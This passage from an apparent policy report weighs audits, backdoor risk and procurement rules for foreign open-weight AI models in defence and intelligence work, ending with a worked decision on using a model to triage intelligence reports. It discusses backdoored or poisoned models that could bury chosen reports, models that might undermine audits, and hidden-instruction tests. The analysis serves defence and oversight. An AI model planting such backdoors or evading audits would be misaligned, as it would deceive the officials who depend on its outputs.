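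An AI auditor can check in minutes whether two weight files match, which is an advantage over the Huawei inspectors. But the inspectors could read the source code, while an AI auditor has no comparable text explaining what a model's weights do. METR's team at Anthropic has six people, compared with 39 at the Huawei inspection centre in Banbury.

The precedent suggests that inspection can't make up for a developer's disorderly records. It doesn't prove that high assurance is impossible, since a supplier with repeatable builds and better engineering might have received a better verdict. It also doesn't show whether the centre would have caught a well-hidden backdoor, because there is no known case to judge by.

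### Could AAL-4 rule out deception?

In their proposal for the assurance levels, Brundage and colleagues write that AAL-4 auditors could "rule out the possibility of materially significant deception by the auditee". They also concede that no form of verification gives absolute guarantees, so "rule out" should be read as expressing very high confidence.

AAL-4 calls for audit teams that share no tools or suppliers, and for specialists who try to defeat the checks, in addition to the logs, inspections and hardware checks listed earlier. Brundage and colleagues think governments would probably have to take part, to enforce the rules and give auditors access to secret information.

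The auditors would also have to know that they had seen everything, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. One way to find hidden training runs is to compare a company's total computing capacity with the work it has declared. Suppose the company has 100,000 GPUs and can account for 99.9% of their time. The remaining 0.1% equals the time of 100 GPUs, or 72,000 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. By the earlier estimate, training Olmo 3 32B on another 100 billion tokens takes about 13,000 GPU-hours, so the company could do that five times a month in the unaccounted time. Some dangerous acts need almost no computing. Brundage and colleagues mention switching off a safety feature and carrying a model's weights out on a USB stick.

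There is still a reasonable case that AAL-4 is attainable. A large deception usually involves many people, and AAL-4 would pay them to report it. If ten employees know about a hidden training run and each independently has a 20% chance of coming forward, the chance that at least one does is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The company would also have to falsify the logs, evade the hardware checks and deceive several audit teams for years. States have used comparable methods to check that rivals they distrusted were complying with arms control treaties.

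This argument is strongest for claims such as "the company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size". It is much weaker for claims that rule out small acts of tampering. If only two employees know, the chance that at least one comes forward falls to 36%, and it may be even lower if both fear the same punishment.

Data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, are one proposed way to give auditors evidence without exposing the company's secrets. Auditors could use one to confirm that a data centre was still running the audited model, without being able to send commands into the data centre. For confidential testing of the model itself, Brundage and colleagues cite a trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but it used only small models that were not in commercial use.

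Apart from the unknown cryptographic flaws and new evasion techniques already mentioned, the main gap in AAL-4 is data poisoning, because a developer can train on poisoned data without knowing it, and so without deceiving anyone.

Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors will eventually also have to deal with models that try to undermine audits. In January 2026 they thought it would be at least a few months before models could do this in very sophisticated ways. Those few months have passed, so auditors can no longer assume that models lack this ability.

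AAL-4 could therefore give the ministry with the missile-warning model strong evidence that the supplier is honest, but the ministry would still need separate evidence that the model will report a real launch.

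## Deciding on defence, intelligence and critical-infrastructure uses

A ministry that can't get proof still has to decide whether to use a model. That decision depends as much on the intended use as on the model, so the ministry should rate the use before anyone becomes attached to a particular product.

### Rating the use

Four questions cover most of what matters:

- Consequence: what is the worst thing a wrong output could cause?
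- Reversibility: could anyone undo the harm, and how quickly?
- Adversary's interest: who would gain from a failure, and could they arrange one?
- Checkability: can a person or a program recognise a wrong output before it takes effect?

It is tempting to score each answer and add up the scores, but a good score on three questions could then hide a fatal answer to the fourth. It is safer to work through the options in order and stop at the first that fits:

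1. If the law bars the model for this use, refuse it.
2. If the harm would be grave and permanent and nobody could check the output in time, refuse every model.
3. If people can check the outputs, or could do so if the job were narrower, restrict the model to that job and put a wrapper around it.
4. If some outputs have to go unchecked but the organisation could recover from the harm, admit the model after an audit, provided the audit could detect the fault an adversary would plant.
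5. If no such audit is available and the doubt concerns the model's origin, replace it with a model trained from scratch, provided that model does the job well enough and has good training records.
6. Otherwise, refuse.

| Use | Worst outcome | Reversible? | Adversary's interest | Checkable? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising published parliamentary debates | An embarrassing mistake | Yes | Low | Yes, against the transcript | Restrict |
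| Advising engineers on transformer faults | A long power cut | Slowly | Moderate | Only in part | Admit after audit |
| Translating intercepted messages in a language few staff read | A misread threat | Sometimes | High | Hardly | Replace |
| Interpreting live missile-warning data | War | No | Very high | Not within minutes | Refuse |

These ratings are judgements, and people who want a tool tend to rate its use generously. Someone outside the project should rate the adversary's interest, and the organisation should plant errors to measure how easily the tool's output can be checked.

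### The rules on government and defence use

| Rule | Who it applies to | Effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence act for 2026, section 1532 | The Pentagon and its contractors | Bars AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Law since December 2025 |
| Same act, section 6604 | US intelligence agencies | Orders them to remove DeepSeek | Law since December 2025 |
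| Homeland Security order 2026-01 | US federal civilian agencies and many contractors | Bars DeepSeek and products built with it | In effect since July 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Gives the US government early access to powerful models | Signed in June 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Developers and users in the EU | Exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | In force, with some civilian duties postponed |
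| JSP 936 | The British Ministry of Defence | Sets internal rules for dependable AI | Issued in November 2024 |

Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's ban covers any company under unmitigated control or influence from one of the four countries, companies on certain American blacklists, and any company that DeepSeek's parent, High Flyer, owns, funds or supports. The defence secretary can grant waivers case by case, for purposes including scientific research, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Legis1 describes the separate instruction to the intelligence agencies.

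The same act requires the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it buys. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) says the rules will cover data poisoning and tampering, and will apply to a model's weights and the data used to develop it. The Pentagon will then put the rules into its contracts, so military buyers may eventually get some of the training evidence that civilian buyers have to negotiate for.

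The Homeland Security order names only DeepSeek, so it doesn't stop a civilian agency from using Qwen or Kimi. But Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) says the order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek, and that affected contractors have three business days to report any they find. Rakuten AI 3.0, the Japanese model built on DeepSeek V3, would presumably be covered.

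The reasons for that order mostly concern DeepSeek's own service. The department says that DeepSeek stores data in China and could pass it to the authorities there, and it points to flaws in the company's iPhone app, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). These concerns don't apply to weights running on an agency's isolated servers. Reuters' *US bans Chinese AI DeepSeek from civilian government agency IT systems* (2026) reports that the department also says the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which is a possibility rather than a finding.

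These rules could soon change. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House version of next year's defence act would create a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. Congress was still negotiating the final text on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

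The EU AI Act exempts defence systems only while their use is exclusively military or related to national security. If a ministry lends its system to the police for ordinary investigations, the Act applies to that use. The exemption covers AI systems, not general-purpose models, so a company that sells such a model in the EU still has to publish its training summary even if a ministry is among its customers. A civilian grid operator is not exempt just because its grid matters to national security.

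JSP 936 is an internal policy of Britain's Ministry of Defence, and it applies to suppliers mainly through their contracts. It covers AI systems from planning to retirement and applies five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reduction of bias and harm, and reliability. It also requires each major part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, which helps settle who should answer for a decision like the one worked through below.

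### The secret review under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the US government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other selected partners receive it. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret American networks, then decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026).

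*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House decided to keep the details of this arrangement secret. The details were still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the arrangement covers.

Some of this secrecy is justified. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, but objects that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress. De Mooy draws a comparison with export controls on encryption and computer hardware, where the government published the technical thresholds but kept its assessment methods classified. Doing the same for AI would let developers know in advance whether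 their models needed a review.

A vendor's statement to a ministry that its model has completed the review is very weak evidence unless the ministry can see the result. Even the full result would mainly show how well the model can hack, and a model that hacks poorly could still keep a crucial intelligence report from being noticed.

### The case for keeping Chinese models out

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. The committees want to ban Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

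The committees' best argument is that waiting for proof of harm can make removal harder and more expensive. Congress received a warning about Huawei and ZTE equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Models inside other companies' products are harder to find than radio masts, so a government that waits may have to remove them from thousands of places without knowing where they are.

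The committees also worry about dependence on Chinese models. They say some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) adds that widespread use of Chinese systems spreads their security weaknesses and gives Chinese intelligence more targets, even if Beijing does nothing to bring this about.

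The evidence of danger from the models themselves is weaker. The committees cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The breaches show what criminals can do with such a model, but a ban on government use wouldn't have stopped them. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy", because any AI system might have risks that are hard to detect. He prefers another of the report's proposals, a national programme to build competitive American open-weight models.

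Booz Allen proposes that organisations block Chinese models by default. This rule is easy to apply and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the model, which makes sense when a wrong approval could do far more harm than a wrong refusal. But the firm's own trials only weakly support judging models by country, because the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 wrote the most secure code of the five models tested.

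A rule based on country can still be reasonable where tests can't settle the matter. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that in 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky because Russian law could compel it to help the intelligence services, regardless of the quality of its software. The comparison fits a hosted Chinese service well but a downloaded model less well, because antivirus software has privileged access to a computer and receives regular updates from its maker, whereas weights on an isolated server receive nothing from their developer.

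### Testing and labelling as alternatives

A Just Security article proposes that the government first test Chinese models and publish the results quickly. NIST would then turn the results into standards for all models, including American ones, and the Commerce Department would use the evidence to restrict particular models, developers or uses. The article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a solid testing operation.

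It argues that nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded, and that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allies. Some existing evidence is specific enough to be useful. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write severely flawed code when a prompt touched on topics politically sensitive in China. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that the same model distorted facts about the Baltic states.

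The proposal claims too much when it lists backdoors among the things testers can measure and says a model that met the standards "would be considered safe". Although testers can measure how susceptible a model is to hidden instructions, they can't determine whether it contains a well-made backdoor, so a model could pass every test and still be unfit to sort intelligence reports. For that use, the Commerce Department would have to decide by jurisdiction instead.

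Another option is to label products that contain Chinese models and let buyers choose. If the label names the exact model, an operator can find every affected product as soon as someone discovers a fault. A ban requires the same information, since an agency can't remove a model it doesn't know it has. Just Security is therefore too harsh in calling labels meaningless without public evaluations. But a label doesn't make a product safer by itself, and a buyer under pressure to save money may ignore it.

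The House report says American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when used through a provider's interface. Uren notes that the report didn't examine the cost of running models on private servers, which is how a ministry would probably use them. He also reports that in August 2026 about 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

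The best policy is probably to ban some uses and require safeguards for others. Governments can reasonably bar a hostile state's models from uses where people can't check the outputs, because no test could justify an exception. For other uses, published tests, accurate labels and isolated hosting would give most of a ban's protection at a lower cost.

### What the lack of a known backdoor is worth

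In August 2026 the technology magazine Rest of World reported that nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model. How much comfort that offers depends on how likely people would have been to find one. If p is the chance of a backdoor judged beforehand and d is the chance that existing searches would have found it, then

P(backdoor | none found) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose a ministry initially estimates a 5% chance that a model has a backdoor, and searches then find none. If the searches would have found 90% of such backdoors, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If they would have found only 10%, it falls to about 4.5%.

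For a backdoor made by a capable state, d is probably low because the published scanners have limits. For crude tampering, d is much higher because thousands of people use these models every day, and many of them would be keen to find a backdoor.

Open weights also give a developer a reason not to tamper with its models. It can't recall a released file, so researchers with better tools could find the tampering ten years later. Discovery would badly damage the export business that the House committees describe. This is a fair argument for starting with a low estimate of the likelihood of tampering, though a state might accept the commercial loss in return for an advantage in a war.

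### When the foreign model is American

Many governments have similar worries about American models. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that some of the department's privacy concerns could also apply to American models. The reasoning behind the Kaspersky ban applies to American companies as well, since American law can compel them to give data to intelligence agencies.

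Executive Order 14409 raises a new concern because a foreign ministry might receive a model only after the NSA has had up to 30 days to study it. The NSA could by then know of weaknesses that the ministry does not, though this is not evidence of misuse. Under the order, American officials also help choose which partners get a model early. Conner says it is unresolved whether this arrangement prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

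Customers have already lost access to Anthropic's models, which were suspended for 19 days. According to De Mooy, the suspension showed every customer that the government could switch off a critical supplier without published criteria or a clear route to reinstatement.

Governments can also act against domestic suppliers. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A ministry in another country should find out why a supplier was given such a label before treating it as evidence about the model.

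For an ally of the United States, the risk of deliberate sabotage is probably much lower with an American model than with a Chinese one. But if the American model is closed, the ally can examine less of it and cannot keep a copy. American open-weight models are a compromise, although Uren considers them weaker than the Chinese ones. A government that sees the United States as an adversary should assess American models the way the US government assesses Chinese ones.

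### A ministry that wants to sort intelligence reports

Suppose a European defence ministry receives 2,000 intelligence reports a day, about 20 of them urgent. Fifteen analysts read them in order of arrival and spend three minutes on each, so an urgent report can wait for most of a day. The ministry wants a model to put the urgent reports first. The best model it can run on its own isolated servers is a foreign open-weight one, and some of the reports concern the developer's own country. These figures are illustrative.

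The consequences of failure are serious, because a buried report could describe a planned attack. Analysts can still read a delayed report, but perhaps too late. The adversary's interest is extremely high. Checking is easy, however, as long as analysts keep reading every report.

The third option in the procedure therefore applies. The ministry restricts the model to setting the reading order, and analysts still read every report within 24 hours. Warnings that need a response within minutes bypass the model and go to a duty officer.

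The ministry then sets an error budget, which states how much failure of each kind it will accept:

- False alarms: the fast queue has room for 150 reports a day. After the 20 urgent ones, that leaves 130 places, so the model can wrongly promote at most 6.6% of the routine reports.
- Ordinary misses: at most 1% of urgent reports may fall outside the fast queue, or about 73 a year.
- Sabotage: for any report an adversary wants to hide, the chance that tampering with the model keeps it from being recognised within a day must be at most one in 1,000.

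Sabotage needs its own limit because it can have little effect on the overall miss rate. A backdoor that buried 30 urgent reports a year about one army's movements would affect only 0.4% of all urgent reports, well within the limit for ordinary misses.

#### What the evidence supports

Testing can show whether the model meets the first two limits. The ministry runs it on 3,000 urgent reports from its archive, which is secret and so can't have been in the training data. The model ranks 12 of them (0.4%) too low, with a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.65%. It also wrongly promotes 90 of 2,000 routine reports (4.5%). Both rates are within the limits and should stay there if next year's reports resemble the archived ones.

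The ministry adds two tests for specific risks. In the first, it replaces the name of the developer's country with another country's in 1,000 reports and checks whether the ranking changes. This could expose an open political bias like the one Estonia's service found. In the second, it asks a skilled attacker to hide instructions in reports, such as an instruction in a captured document to treat it as routine. Any adversary could try this against any model without the developer's help.

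Disclosure provides little assurance because the developer has published no training data and the ministry has no contract under which it could request any. But the file's hash matches that of the public release, so the ministry at least knows it didn't receive a version made specially for it.

Internal examination helps somewhat more. The ministry starts with a 5% chance of a backdoor, which the lack of any public discovery lowers to 4.5%. Its specialists scan and probe the model and find nothing. Even if they would have caught half of the backdoors a state might plant, a generous assumption, the chance falls only to about 2.3%, which is 23 times the limit for sabotage.

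Human review brings the risk within the limit. The ministry plants 150 urgent reports among those the model ranked lowest, and the analysts catch them all, so the upper bound on their miss rate is 2%. The chance that the model has a backdoor and an analyst misses a report it buried is then about 2.3% × 2%, or one in 2,200.

That result depends on how carefully the analysts read. They will soon learn that low-ranked reports are dull and may read them less carefully. An adversary who can influence a report's wording could also make it look routine to both the model and the analyst. Multiplying the two rates would then be too optimistic. The ministry should therefore plant new reports every month, some of them written to look dull, and mix a few low-ranked reports into the fast queue.

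On these figures, the ministry can use the model to set the reading order. This doesn't reduce the number of staff needed, but analysts see most of the urgent reports within the hour.

#### What would reverse the decision

The decision depends most on the number of readers. Suppose the finance department sees how well the model works and cuts the 15 analysts to five. Five analysts can read only a third of the reports, so a buried report has about a 67% chance of going unrecognised. The risk of successful sabotage rises to about 15 in 1,000, 15 times the limit, and the ministry has to stop using the model even though the model itself has not changed.

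The ministry could stop having people read any of the low-ranked reports only if it reduced the chance of a backdoor from 5% to 0.1%. To do that, its own searches and the public ones would together need to catch about 98% of the backdoors a state could plant. No published method comes close to showing this for a large model.

A model trained from scratch wouldn't automatically solve the problem either. With five analysts, the ministry would have to judge the chance of tampering to be below about 0.15%, even after allowing for poisoned data and insiders. The new model might also perform worse. If it misses 1.5% of urgent reports, it will miss about 110 a year instead of 29, which exceeds the limit for ordinary misses.

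| Change in the facts | New decision |
|---|---|
| The ministry cuts the analysts from 15 to five | Refuse the foreign model |
| The model ranks reports lower when they name the developer's country | Refuse it |
| The reports are all published news articles that nobody relies on for warning | Allow it with only spot checks |
| A domestic model trained from scratch meets the same limits on misses and false alarms | Replace the foreign model if the cost is acceptable |
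| The ministry is the Pentagon and the developer is Chinese | Refuse it unless the defence secretary grants a waiver |

### The decision record

The ministry should record its decision so that a successor can see what it was based on. The person who accepts the residual risk should have the power to refuse it and be accountable for a missed report. That person should not come from the project team, which has too much interest in approval, or from the supplier, which doesn't bear the harm. The record should label estimates such as the 5% starting chance as judgements and name the people who made them, because later readers may otherwise mistake them for measurements.

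| Entry | What the ministry writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | This model, with the recorded file hash and settings, puts at least 99% of urgent reports in the fast queue. Analysts read every report within 24 hours, whatever its rank. |
| Evidence | 12 misses among 3,000 archived urgent reports; 90 false alarms among 2,000 routine ones; no bias in 1,000 paired tests; no successful hidden instructions; nothing found inside the model; all 150 planted reports caught |
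| Residual risk | About a 2% chance of a backdoor, by judgement. A backdoor could delay chosen reports by up to a day, and analysts might miss up to one in 50 of those. |
| Accepted by | The director of intelligence, by name |
| Expires | 30 June 2027, or on any change to the model, its settings or its task |
| Withdrawn if | Analysts leave any report unread for more than 24 hours; they miss more than one planted report in a month; anyone documents a backdoor in this model or one it descends from; the isolation fails; the law changes |

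Renewal should require new tests as well as a new signature, since both the reports and the methods of attack will have changed. The duty officer also needs authority to switch the model off at night without asking the director. Switching it off is easy in this case because the analysts can return within minutes to reading reports in order of arrival. They should practise doing so every month.
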